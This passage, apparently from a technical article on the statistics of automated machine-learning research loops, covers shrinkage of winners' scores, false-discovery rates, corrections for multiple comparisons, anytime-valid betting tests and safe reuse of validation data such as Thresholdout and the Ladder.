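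Shrinkage leaves the order of the scores unchanged if they are all equally noisy, but it can change the winner if some are noisier than others. Suppose tweak A has a measured gain of 2 units from four runs, which halves the noise, and tweak B has a measured gain of 3 units from one run. A's reliability is 0.5 and B's is 0.2, so the estimated gains are 1 unit for A and 0.6 for B, and the developer should choose A. Scores can also differ in noise because a tweak makes training itself noisier, as the smaller batch and smaller depth did on Zanolini and Le's Mac mini.

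The difficulty is finding the prior. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how companies can estimate it from their past experiments. (In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users.) An automated researcher's log can serve a similar purpose. If 1,000 measured effects have a variance of 1.25 and repeated runs of the baseline put the noise variance at 1, the true effects have a variance of about 0.25.

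This subtraction is very sensitive to errors in the noise estimate. If the noise is 5% larger than the developer thinks, the variance of the true effects falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and the reliability from 0.20 to 0.12. If it is 5% smaller, the reliability rises to 0.28. Ren's 693 runs of unchanged code were enough to estimate the noise to within about 5%. With ten runs, the estimate could easily be off by 25%, and then the developer can't tell from the log whether the search was full of useful changes or contained none.

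The average effect is uncertain for a different reason, which is that every tweak is compared with the same noisy baseline. If 1,000 tweaks score one unit above the baseline on average, the tweaks may be good, or the baseline may have scored low by chance. We can find out which by running the baseline more times, but not by testing more tweaks.

Shrinkage also assumes that a tweak's true effect comes from the same distribution as those of the others in the log. When autoresearch changed the random seed from 42 to 137, anyone who read the edit could tell that its true effect was zero, but the formula would still have estimated it at a fifth of the measured gain. A developer can use separate priors for different kinds of edits, such as learning rate changes and new layer designs, but each prior is then estimated from fewer experiments.

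### When a few changes are very good

The strongest objection to routine shrinkage is that it assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. In many fields, most ideas achieve almost nothing and a few achieve a great deal. Such effects have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve with the same standard deviation, so an extreme winner is more likely to be real.

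Consider a second population of tweaks, in which one in 100 gains 5 units and the other 99 do nothing. The standard deviation of the true effects is 0.50, almost the same as before, so the reliability is still about 0.2. But a search through 1,000 tweaks will include about ten of the good ones. The winner will almost certainly be one of them, with a measured gain of about 6.5 units and a true gain of 5. The shrinkage formula for bell curves would estimate its true gain at only 1.3 units.

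With the correct prior, the size of the correction depends heavily on the measured gain. A tweak with a measured gain of 3 units has an 11% chance of being one of the good ones, so its expected true gain is about 0.5 units. A tweak with a measured gain of 4 units has a 95% chance, and its expected true gain is 4.7 units, which is more than the measured gain.

In the 2026 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues simulated true effects from distributions with increasingly fat tails and corrected the winners with a bell-curve prior. With the fattest tails, the corrected estimates were worse than the uncorrected ones. Their own method, which lets the amount of shrinkage vary by experiment, did much better in these cases. In *Good, great, or lucky?*, Polson and Scott (2012) used a fat-tailed prior to search the records of 53,038 companies for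 firms with lasting success. Such a prior shrinks middling results strongly and leaves the most extreme ones nearly unchanged.

Fat tails also affect how a developer should divide a fixed number of runs among tweaks. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that a few large, precise experiments are best when the tails are not too fat. When most of the gains come from rare, very large successes, it is better to test many ideas less precisely, since small experiments can detect successes that large. The two populations of tweaks follow the same pattern. The table shows the winner's average true gain when 1,000 runs are divided among different numbers of tweaks.

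| Tweaks tested | Runs per tweak | True gain with bell-curve effects | True gain if 1 tweak in 100 gains 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.72 | 5.00 |
| 250 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.59 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.06 | 3.17 |
| 40 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

With bell-curve effects, testing 1,000 tweaks once each is the worst plan in the table, and testing 100 tweaks ten times each gains almost 50% more. The single-run plan is the best when the effects are fat-tailed. Whether autoresearch should run each tweak only once therefore depends partly on how often a tweak brings a very large gain.

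True gains probably shrink as a recipe improves. On the Mac mini, where the starting recipe had an obvious problem, one run would have been enough to detect the gain from halving the depth. Late in the Parameter Golf search, Ning and colleagues' agents were keeping changes worth a few millionths of a bit per byte. A developer who learns the prior for true gains from the early part of a log may therefore trust later winners too much.

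A fat tail can also consist of harmful effects. Suppose that one tweak in 100 loses 5 units and the rest do nothing. The standard deviation is again 0.50, so the bell-curve formula still gives a true gain of about 0.6 units for the best of 1,000 tweaks. The actual gain is zero, because no tweak helps. Hu and Tang found that the bell-curve model overstated reliability where effects had fat tails, and in their data the extreme effects were mostly harmful. Loops that edit training code also produce many disastrous changes. A developer who estimates s should therefore look at the two tails separately, because harmful tweaks raise s and make the winners look more trustworthy.

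### The best choice and the chosen one

A developer may also want to know how much better the best tweak in the search was than the one the loop chose. Berman and colleagues separate this question from the overstatement. In their terms, the *selective* winner's curse is the winner's measured value minus its own true value, which is the overstatement used so far. The *global* winner's curse is the winner's measured value minus the true value of the best option available. Regret is the true value lost by not choosing that best option. The three are linked by

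selective curse − global curse = regret.

In the worked example with 1,000 tweaks and bell-curve effects, the best tweak has a true gain of 1.62 units on average. The winner, which is the tweak with the highest measured gain, has a measured gain of 3.62 and a true gain of 0.72. The selective curse is therefore 2.90 units, the global curse 2.00, and the regret 0.90. The loop finds a useful change but gets less than half of the available gain.

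The selective curse matters for predicting how the new recipe will perform, while regret matters more for deciding whether to revisit the rejected tweaks. Shrinking every score by the same factor reduces the selective curse but not regret, because the same tweak still ranks first. To reduce regret, the developer needs less noisy scores.

Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations and found that none was best for every purpose. The uncorrected score gave the least biased estimate when the options differed greatly, but a method called cross-fitting did better when they were similar. Cross-fitting chooses the winner on one part of the data, estimates its value on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. The uncorrected scores were best for choosing an option with low regret, since they use all the data to make the choice.

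Removing bias can also make an estimate less precise. Berman and colleagues warn that this matters most when a company compares a new version with a default that already works well. The corrected estimate may be right on average but vary so much that the company can't tell whether the new version is an improvement.

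## How many accepted changes are false, and what corrections for multiple comparisons do

Shrinkage estimates how much an accepted change gained. A developer may also want to know how many accepted changes gained nothing, for instance before simplifying the recipe or describing one of them in a paper. That number depends on the test and on the base rate, which is the share of proposed changes that are real improvements.

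### Base rates

Suppose an agent tries 5,000 changes. Fifty of them improve the model by one unit and the other 4,950 do nothing. The agent runs each change once, against a well-measured baseline. A real improvement scores above the baseline 84% of the time, so keep-if-better accepts about 42 of the 50. It also accepts half of the null changes, or 2,475. About 98% of the accepted changes are false positives.

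A stricter test still accepts mostly null changes. In a 5% test, a null change passes 5% of the time. The test's power is the chance that a real improvement passes, and reaching 50% power here takes about three runs per change. Such a test accepts 25 real improvements and about 248 null changes, so 91% of the accepted changes are false. The 5% limits only the share of null changes that pass, so the share of accepted changes that are null can be much higher.

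The reasoning comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which applied it to medical research. Let R be the number of real improvements tried for each null change, and α (alpha) the chance that a null change passes. Then

share of accepted changes that are real = power × R/(power × R + α).

With R = 50/4,950, or about 0.01, the formula gives a 9% chance that an accepted change is real. An accepted change is more likely to be real than false only if power × R is larger than α. With one real improvement for every 99 null changes, even a test that never missed a real improvement would need an α of about 1% or less. Ioannidis's example is a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and an α of 5%, a variant that barely passes the test has only a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten, which is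 12 times its chance before the study.

Website tests have a much better base rate. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analyzed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that about 70% of the true effects were zero. Of the results that were significant at the 5% level, 18% to 25% were false. With a base rate of 30% and power of 50%, the formula gives a similar figure, 19%.

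The base rate for training changes is much less certain. Karpathy's loop kept about 3% of its changes, but some of those may be useless and some of the rejected ones good, so the base rate may be higher or lower. Hu and Tang provide a more direct estimate, though for agents that rewrite a model's instructions rather than its training code. They scored every proposal from several loops on 600 held-out questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current instructions, depending on the model and the task, and most of the others did harm.

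### What a new score has to beat

The figure of 2,475 false positives depends on comparing every change with the same well-measured baseline. Autoresearch instead compares each new score with the incumbent's stored score, which greatly changes the number of false positives.

The earlier estimate of about six acceptances from 700 null changes is one case of a general formula. If K changes are all null and the starting score also comes from one run, the expected number of acceptances is

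1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K + 1) ≈ ln(K + 1) − 0.42.

Each term in the sum is the chance that the next change gets the best score so far. The sum is 4.2 for 100 null changes and 8.1 for 5,000. The size and shape of the noise don't affect it, as long as all the runs are equally noisy. A useless change that makes training noisier has a better chance of setting a record. With 700 null changes, the number of acceptances has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so Karpathy's 20 or so acceptances are about six standard deviations above the number expected from luck alone.

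If the loop reran the incumbent alongside every new change, each null change would beat it half the time, and the loop would accept about 350 of the 700. Zanolini and Le tested their renamed variable this way, which is why it passed 8 times out of 20. A developer who starts rerunning the incumbent to improve the loop may increase false positives more than fiftyfold, unless the loop also requires new changes to beat it by a margin.

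Because luck inflates the stored score, it blocks real improvements as well as null changes. After 700 null changes, the stored score is about 3.1 units above the recipe's true average. A change with a true gain of 1 unit then needs at least 2.1 units of luck to pass, which happens about 2% of the time. If the loop had rerun both the current recipe and the changed one, the change would have passed 76% of the time. The stored score also rises as the search goes on, so a good idea is more likely to pass if the agent tries it early.

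Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. In their loops with 16 selection questions, the gains from changes accepted against an already selected incumbent were overestimated by 5.2 points on average. A model that assumed fresh questions predicted 9.7 points. The smaller overestimate is consistent with a hidden margin, although Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. They are also unsure whether lock-in made the loops miss much improvement. About 14% of the late proposals were better than the incumbent by 0 to 1.8 points, and almost none of these were accepted, but differences that small are within the measurement error.

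Stored scores cause a further problem when several people or agents share one incumbent. QSB, a public contest to speed up a defense against quantum attacks, runs each entry once and compares its score with the stored score of the best entry so far. *Who Moved the Frontier?* proves that if every check reruns the incumbent, useless copies of the best entry don't affect anyone else's chances. This guarantee fails with a stored score, because a copy may score higher by chance and everyone would then have to beat that higher score.

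### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Corrections for multiple comparisons start from p-values. A change's p-value is the probability that a null change would score at least as well. If the noise is 1 unit, a measured effect of 2 units has a p-value of 0.023. A 5% test accepts every change with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Applied to 20 null changes, it accepts at least one of them 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

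The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below α by dividing α by the number of tests, K. The chance that at least one of K events happens is never larger than the sum of their chances, so if each test has at most an α/K chance of a false positive, the chance of any false positive is at most α. This holds even when the tests are dependent, as they are when every change is compared with the same baseline.

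Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and accepts at least as many changes. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Until the method makes its first error, every change it has accepted is real, so only the remaining changes could be null and α needs to be divided only among those.

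In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of accepted changes that are false positives. *Design of Bayesian A/B Tests Controlling False Discovery Rates and Power* (2023) prefers this rate for website tests because family-wise control further reduces power in tests that often have too little already. For a chosen rate q, the Benjamini-Hochberg method gives the i-th smallest p-value a limit of i × q/K. It finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that change and every change with a smaller p-value. With a cutoff at t, at most about K × t null changes should pass, so if i changes pass in total, the false share is at most about K × t/i. The method picks the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below q.

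The table applies the three methods to eight changes, with α and q both at 5%.

| Rank | Measured effect | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 0.019 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 0.022 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
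| 6 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | −0.84 | 0.80 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Keep-if-better would have accepted seven changes, and a significance test without a correction accepts five. Bonferroni accepts only the first, Holm the first two, and Benjamini-Hochberg the first four. The third change's p-value is slightly above its own Benjamini-Hochberg limit, but the procedure still accepts it because the fourth change's p-value is within its limit.

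Bonferroni lowers the limit for the 5,000 changes to 0.05/5,000, or one in 100,000. A change tested with a single run then has to gain at least 4.26 units to be accepted, and a real improvement of 1 unit almost never does. Running each change more times reduces the noise in its average, and the table shows how many of the 50 real improvements each method then finds.

| Runs per change | Total runs | 5% test, uncorrected | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
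|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 13 | 0.03 | under 0.1 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 32 | 0.6 | under 1 |
| 9 | 45,000 | 46 | 5 | 13 |
| 16 | 80,000 | 50 | 20 | 37 |
| 25 | 125,000 | 50 | 38 | 48 |

The uncorrected test accepts another 248 null changes in every row. Bonferroni accepts about one null change per 20 searches, and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts about two per search with 16 runs per change. Both corrections therefore limit false acceptances as intended, but with only one run per change they leave the developer with almost no accepted changes. Running every change 16 times would take 80,000 runs, or about nine months on one GPU at five minutes per run. Two-stage designs would save much of that time by repeating only the changes that looked promising after the first run.

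### Changes that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs the complete list of p-values, but an automated researcher has to accept or reject each change before proposing the next one, and it may not know how many changes there will be.

The simplest solution is to divide α among the tests in advance, in shares that add up to no more than 1 even if the search never ends. For example, test number t can get the share 1/(t(t + 1)). With α at 5%, the limit is then 0.025 for the first change, 0.00045 for the tenth and about one in ten million for the 700th. If the search were known in advance to stop at 700 changes, the Bonferroni limit could be used instead, and it is about 700 times higher than the limit for the 700th change here.

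Online methods for the false discovery rate relax the limits when the loop has already accepted changes. One method, e-LOND, multiplies each limit by the number of earlier acceptances plus one. After 20 acceptances, the limit for the 700th change is 21 times as high as it would be with none, or about one in 500,000. This makes sense for a false discovery rate because one more error matters less among 20 accepted changes than it would alone. But false acceptances also raise the limit, so early mistakes make later ones more likely.

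The choice of correction method greatly affects how many real changes are found. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) reports a simulation in which 5% of 500 proposed changes were real and four online methods used the same evidence. The method that controlled the family-wise error rate found 41.5% of the real changes and e-LOND found 61.9%, while two newer methods, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, found about 89%. The share of false acceptances stayed below 0.1% for all four, far under what the methods allow, so all four were probably stricter than necessary.

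### Stopping when the evidence is good enough

A developer who adds seeds to a promising change one by one will be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks significant. An ordinary 5% test is valid only if the number of runs is fixed beforehand. If the developer checks a two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches of runs, a change with no effect will look significant at least once about 19% of the time. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimated that about 73% of experimenters on a website-testing platform stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, and that this raised the false discovery rate among those tests from 33% to 40%.

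Anytime-valid tests allow such stopping. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) presents one for agents that edit their own instructions. The incumbent and the candidate answer the same questions, and only questions that exactly one of them gets right count. The test works like a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a wealth of 1 and staking half of the current wealth on each question that counts. The wealth grows by half if the candidate was right and falls by half if the incumbent was right. The loop accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20, which is 1/α for an α of 5%.

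A candidate that is no better than the incumbent wins at most half of the disagreements, so the average wealth never rises above 1. Such a candidate can therefore reach 20 at most one time in 20, because reaching it more often would push the average above 1. This holds no matter when the developer stops, a result called Ville's inequality. Eight wins in a row are enough to accept a candidate (1.5⁸ = 25.6). With one loss, it needs ten wins.

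ZayxShawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 questions to decide which edits to keep and 120 others to check those decisions. In one set of runs, the starting instructions contained a deliberately harmful line, so removing it was a known, large improvement. Keep-if-better accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of those brought no gain on the check questions. PACE accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. But an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well, so this result is evidence for testing in general and little evidence for the betting. In other runs, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Keep-if-better then accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, most of them useless, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The keep-if-better edits lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points.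 Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs, but not in the study they had planned in advance.

PACE is much worse at finding small improvements. When ZayxShawn made the harmful line milder, so that removing it gained only 18 points, PACE gained 14 of them and keep-if-better gained all 18. Part of the reason is that PACE always bets half its wealth. One win and one loss together reduce the wealth, so it tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. The test will therefore usually reject a candidate that wins 60%, even though it is better than the incumbent. Betting a fifth of the wealth would suit that candidate best, but it would still typically need about 150 disagreements, far more than 40 questions can provide.

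The same test could compare training runs, with one bet for each pair of runs. A change that gains 1 unit wins 76% of such pairs, so reaching 20 would take about 21 pairs on average. The plan with a fixed number of runs needed 13 on each side for an 80% chance of acceptance. The betting test needs more runs partly because it counts only which run was better, not by how much. But the developer can stop testing a useless change after a few pairs, or keep testing a doubtful one, without invalidating the test.

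PACE's 5% applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tests 700 useless candidates could still accept up to 35 of them. Guo applied an anytime-valid test to a stream of useless candidates without correcting across the stream, and by the 500th candidate the loop had accepted at least one in 99.9% of simulated runs. ZayxShawn tried an online correction for the false discovery rate but rejected it because, with a strict setting, it missed even the large planted improvement. Both findings are plausible. A developer who needs a guarantee for the whole run needs a correction across candidates, but that correction can miss even large improvements when each decision rests on 40 questions.

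### What corrections can't repair

A correction affects which changes pass but doesn't adjust their measured effects, so those effects are still overstated. In the example with 5,000 changes, a real improvement of 1 unit that passes the Bonferroni limit on a single run has a measured effect of about 4.5 units on average. Using 16 runs per change lowers that average to 1.24 units. In a simulation for *Who Moved the Frontier?*, the gains measured on the runs used to decide which changes to accept added up to 6.97 bits per byte, while the true gains added up to 3.19.

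Every correction also depends on a complete count of trials. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes and reports the 20 best. If all 700 were null, a developer who divides 5% by 20 instead of 700 should expect nearly two false positives. Contestants in public contests can easily hide trials. In ECDSA.Fail, a contest to design better circuits, the test inputs depend on the submitted circuit and on an arbitrary number chosen by the contestant, who can try many numbers privately and submit the one that gives the best result. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a count of 19 such entries among 400 accepted ones. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants choose how many runs to make and which logs to post.

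The p-value for a claim about a training recipe must also account for variation between runs, so the test should treat each run as one independent observation. A validation set with millions of bytes can make the difference between two trained models look extremely significant, but that p-value only concerns those two models. In Guo's simulation of this error, observations came in strongly correlated groups. A useless candidate passed 73% of the time when the test treated every observation as independent, and 1.3% of the time when it treated each group as one observation.

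The hardest assumption for an automated loop to meet is that the test data wasn't used to design the change. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of false acceptances: choosing the best of several candidates, testing many times, and adapting new candidates to earlier results on the same data. Standard corrections handle the first two but not the third. A candidate designed around the quirks of a test set is no longer independent of it, so its p-value is no longer valid.

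Guo measured the effect with candidates that all fell short of the standard for acceptance, so every pass was a false acceptance. When a program chose the candidate before seeing the test data, 0.05% passed. When it used the test data to choose the most favorable of 64 variants and tested that variant on the same data, 3.8% passed, about 73 times as many. Testing the chosen variant on new data lowered the rate to 0.06%.

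Sun and colleagues try to make it safe to reuse test data by telling the agent only whether the loop accepted a candidate, not the candidate's score. The candidates can then depend on the test data only through a list of yes-or-no decisions and which candidate won, and the method corrects for every list that could have occurred. In their experiments with a table of forest data, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false under other rules, and none were false under this method. Autoresearch gives its agent the full score after every run, so the method's guarantee does not apply to it.

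### Total gain or few errors

Many developers would object that they want the lowest loss, not an error-free list of changes, and that a null change in the recipe does no harm. On this view, a rule that accepts 42 real improvements along with 2,475 useless changes is far better than one that accepts nothing.

The objection is correct if useless changes do no harm. Suppose that gains add up, and that every accepted change has a small downside that the score doesn't measure, such as extra code to maintain. The table shows the net gain from the 5,000 single runs, in units of noise.

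| Rule | Real / null changes accepted | No cost per change | Cost of 0.02 units | Cost of 0.1 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 42 / 2,475 | 42 | −8 | −210 |
| 5% test | 13 / 248 | 13 | 8 | −13 |
| Bonferroni | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Best threshold for that cost | varies | 50 | 9 | 0.4 |

With no penalty, the best policy is to accept all 5,000 changes without testing them, since none does harm. With a penalty of 0.02 units, the best threshold is a measured effect of 1.2 units, somewhat below the threshold of the 5% test. With a penalty of 0.1 units, single runs are too noisy for any rule to gain much. The right threshold therefore depends on the penalty for a mistake, whereas the 5% convention is fixed regardless of it.

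Several papers on website tests make this argument. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, treat the launch of a new feature as a decision problem instead of a hypothesis test. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) calls the general approach "return-aware" because it aims to maximize the total gain from all experiments. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* states the resulting rule that a company should adopt an idea if and only if its expected quality after the experiment is positive.

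For bell curves, the shrinkage formula turns this into a threshold on the measured gain m. Let μ (mu) be the mean true effect of the proposed changes, and let s, e and r again stand for the spread of the true effects, the noise and the reliability. The estimated true effect is positive when m is larger than −μ(1 − r)/r, and since (1 − r)/r equals e²/s², the rule is

accept if m > −μe²/s².

With e = 1 and s = 0.5, as in the earlier worked example, the threshold is 0.4 units if the average change loses 0.1 units. It rises to 1.645 units, the threshold of a 5% test, if the average change loses 0.41 units. Averaging four runs divides e², and therefore the threshold, by four. If the average change helps, the threshold is negative, and the developer should accept some changes that scored slightly worse than the baseline.

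Hu and Tang point out that a fixed 5% test does not depend on μ or s. In their loops, μ changed quickly. On one task, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction were improvements, but after that the average rewrite hurt performance by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. A loop that follows the expected-value rule would therefore accept nearly everything at first and then become strict.

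The formula needs good estimates of μ and s, especially when s is small, because halving s quadruples the threshold. It also considers one decision at a time and ignores how an accepted change affects later proposals. The stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried did not beat keep-if-better in whole runs on a reused selection set. A developer with no usable prior could follow *Getting the Most Out of A/B Tests Using the Asymptotic Minimax-Regret Criteria*. The paper recommends choosing the option with the better estimate, which is keep-if-better with a fresh comparison, because this minimizes the largest expected loss from a wrong decision. But guarding against the worst case makes less sense when the developer already knows that most proposals are harmful.

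Guo's main simulation gives some support to the objection. A change counted as good only if it helped in two environments, and the loop built each new proposal on the last accepted one. A simple rule based on average scores in both environments had a false discovery rate of 3.4% and reached a final score of 0.705 in the second environment. Guo's best error-controlled method made no false acceptances in 5,000 simulated runs but reached only 0.657, because it accepted far fewer of the good changes. A method that controlled errors but tested only the first environment did worst of the three, reaching 0.489, and 62% of its acceptances were false by the two-environment standard. Measuring both environments mattered more here than controlling the error rate. Strictness doesn't always reduce performance, however. Sun and colleagues' method ended within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

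False positives can also do more harm than adding clutter. Guo notes that each accepted change becomes the base for later proposals, so an error can steer the rest of the search. Someone who believes a problem is solved may also stop working on it. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues assumed that experimenters stop looking for better versions after a false discovery, and estimated the expected loss at 1.95% of the outcome the company was measuring. About three quarters of the effects in their data were smaller than that.

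The expected-value rule is better when the developer wants one good recipe, can remove a change easily, and will judge the changes as a set. Karpathy's 20 changes fit this case because he stacked them and measured the total. Controlling the false discovery rate is better when people will use the individual results, for instance to decide which ideas to study further or to teach the next agent what works. A family-wise correction makes sense for a short list of changes where a single mistake would be expensive, such as changes to a very large training run. A lab can apply different rules to the same log, adding a change to the recipe on weaker evidence than it would need to publish a claim about it.

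## What happens when one validation set is used for thousands of choices

Whatever acceptance rule a loop uses, if it scores every run on the same text, each measured effect has three parts:

measured effect = true effect + seed luck + fit to the selection set.

Suppose an agent finds a setting that helps mostly with tables of numbers, and the validation text happens to contain more tables than usual. If the developer reruns the recipe with fifty new seeds, the gain will appear every time. It will shrink only when the developer scores the models on different text. New text doesn't remove seed luck, however. A model with lucky starting weights really is better, so it will also do well on new text, but the next model trained with the same recipe probably won't.

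In short language-model runs, seed luck probably improves the best score much more than a lucky fit to the validation text does. The earlier estimate was that a limited validation text causes an error of 0.004 bits per byte. If tweaked versions of one recipe share 99% of the variance of that error, each recipe's own part has a standard deviation of only 0.0004. When an agent tests 700 useless changes, a lucky fit to the text can then improve the best score by about 0.001 bits per byte. Seed luck can improve it by about 0.04 if the seed noise is 0.014, as on Zanolini and Le's Mac mini. On a benchmark with a few hundred questions, a lucky fit to the questions can easily have a larger effect than seed luck.

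This estimate assumes that the 700 changes were listed in advance. But an agent reads its log before each proposal, so its later proposals can fit the validation text much more closely.

### When each proposal depends on earlier scores

After a hundred runs, an agent's proposals depend on the validation text even if the agent has never read any of it, because the scores carry information about the text. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described the problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

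The case without adaptation is easier to analyze. Suppose the selection set has n yes-or-no questions and someone has chosen K models in advance. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of a score that is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The probability that at least one of K scores is off by that much is at most K times larger. Setting this total to 5% and solving for t gives

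t = √(ln(40K)/(2n)).

With a selection set of 10,000 questions, all the scores are very likely to be within 2.3 percentage points of their true values for 700 models, and within 2.5 points for 7,000. The error grows roughly in proportion to √(log K/n), where K is the number of models and n is the number of questions, so testing many more models makes the selection set only slightly less reliable if the list of models is fixed in advance.

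Adaptive choices can inflate scores much more. Suppose an agent submits 700 sheets of random yes-or-no answers. It swaps yes and no on every sheet that scores below 50% on the selection set, then combines all 700 sheets by majority vote. Each sheet now matches about 50.4% of the selection set's correct answers on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet scores about 58% on the selection set but 50% on any new questions. With 7,000 sheets, the vote scores about 75% on the selection set, while the best single sheet scores only about 52%.

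The false gain from the vote grows with √(K/n) until it approaches the maximum score. The typical error also grows with √(K/n) if the developer cuts the data into K pieces and uses each piece once. In the worst case, adaptively reusing the whole set is therefore no better than splitting it among the choices. An agent can do something similar to the vote without intending to, by running a loop that combines many small changes because each one scored slightly better.

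The damage depends on how much the agent learns from each test. We can get a guarantee for an adaptive agent by counting every candidate it might have proposed after any possible sequence of results, and using that number in place of K in the formula. The table shows this calculation for 700 tests.

| What the agent learns from each test | Largest likely error with 10,000 questions | With 1,000,000 questions |
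|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all 700 candidates fixed in advance) | 2.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Whether the loop accepted the candidate, with at most 20 acceptances | 6.9 points | 0.7 points |
| The exact score | 57 points | 7.0 points |

These are upper limits, and real errors are usually much smaller. An error limit of 57 points guarantees nothing, since flipping a coin gets half the questions right. Withholding the scores lowers the limit so much because there are far fewer possible histories. For the same reason, Sun and colleagues tell their agent only whether the loop accepted a change.

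### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes Thresholdout, a program that makes a held-out set reusable. The analyst can examine one dataset freely but can reach a second, hidden dataset only through the program. For each candidate, the program compares the scores on the two datasets. If they are close, it returns the score on the open dataset, which gives the analyst almost no new information about the hidden one. If they differ by more than a threshold, the candidate has probably overfitted the open dataset, and the program returns the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the program stops answering.

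The comparison with the threshold is noisy too. The noise provides differential privacy, a limit on how much any single item in the hidden data can change the probability of a given set of answers. With a budget of B, a noise rate of σ (here a setting of the program, not seed noise) and n hidden items, replacing one item changes that probability by at most a factor of

e^(2B/(σn)).

For example, B = 20, σ = 0.01 and n = 10,000 give a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. The closer this factor is to 1, the less an agent can fit individual items. Halving the size of the hidden set would require twice the noise or half the budget to keep the same protection. In a training loop, the usual validation text could serve as the open dataset and a second text as the hidden set. The agent could then ask thousands of questions, because the budget shrinks only when the results on the two texts disagree.

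Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler method for the public leaderboards of machine learning contests. According to Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the idea is that a researcher only needs to know whether a model improved on the previous best. The Ladder starts with a best error rate of 100%. When a contestant submits a model, the Ladder computes its error rate on the hidden data. If this is lower than the best so far by more than a margin η, the Ladder publishes the new figure. Otherwise, it shows the old best again, and the contestant learns only that the model didn't beat it by more than η.

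The best error rate falls by at least η at each update, so there can be at most 1/η updates. The number of possible histories then depends mainly on when the updates happened, as with the 20 acceptances in the table. A larger margin leaks less information but hides larger real improvements. If we balance these two errors and ignore constants, the total error is about

(log K/n)^(1/3).

With 10,000 questions, this is about 9 points for 700 submissions and 10 points for 7,000, while √(K/n) rises from 26 points to 84. The Ladder's guarantee is loose, but it barely weakens as submissions increase. Blum and Hardt report that the Ladder withstood practical attacks and remained useful on real submissions from a Kaggle contest.

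This protection weakens if one person opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten agents that each had their own Ladder and shared their results would therefore need about ten times as much validation data as one agent. If all ten used a single Ladder with one shared best score, they would count as one account.

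Autoresearch already resembles the Ladder, except that it requires no margin and shows the agent the exact score of every rejected change. A developer could fix both with a few lines of code, but the agent could then no longer tell a change that almost helped from one that did serious harm, and gains of a few millionths of a bit per byte would not count as improvements. The Ladder also doesn't correct for lucky seeds. A model that really is better, but only because of its seed, would still clear the margin, so the loop would still need reruns.

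### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Researchers have reused some test sets for years, with much less damage than the worst case allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones, usually by a larger margin. If researchers had been fitting the old test set, the newer models should have lost part of their lead. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

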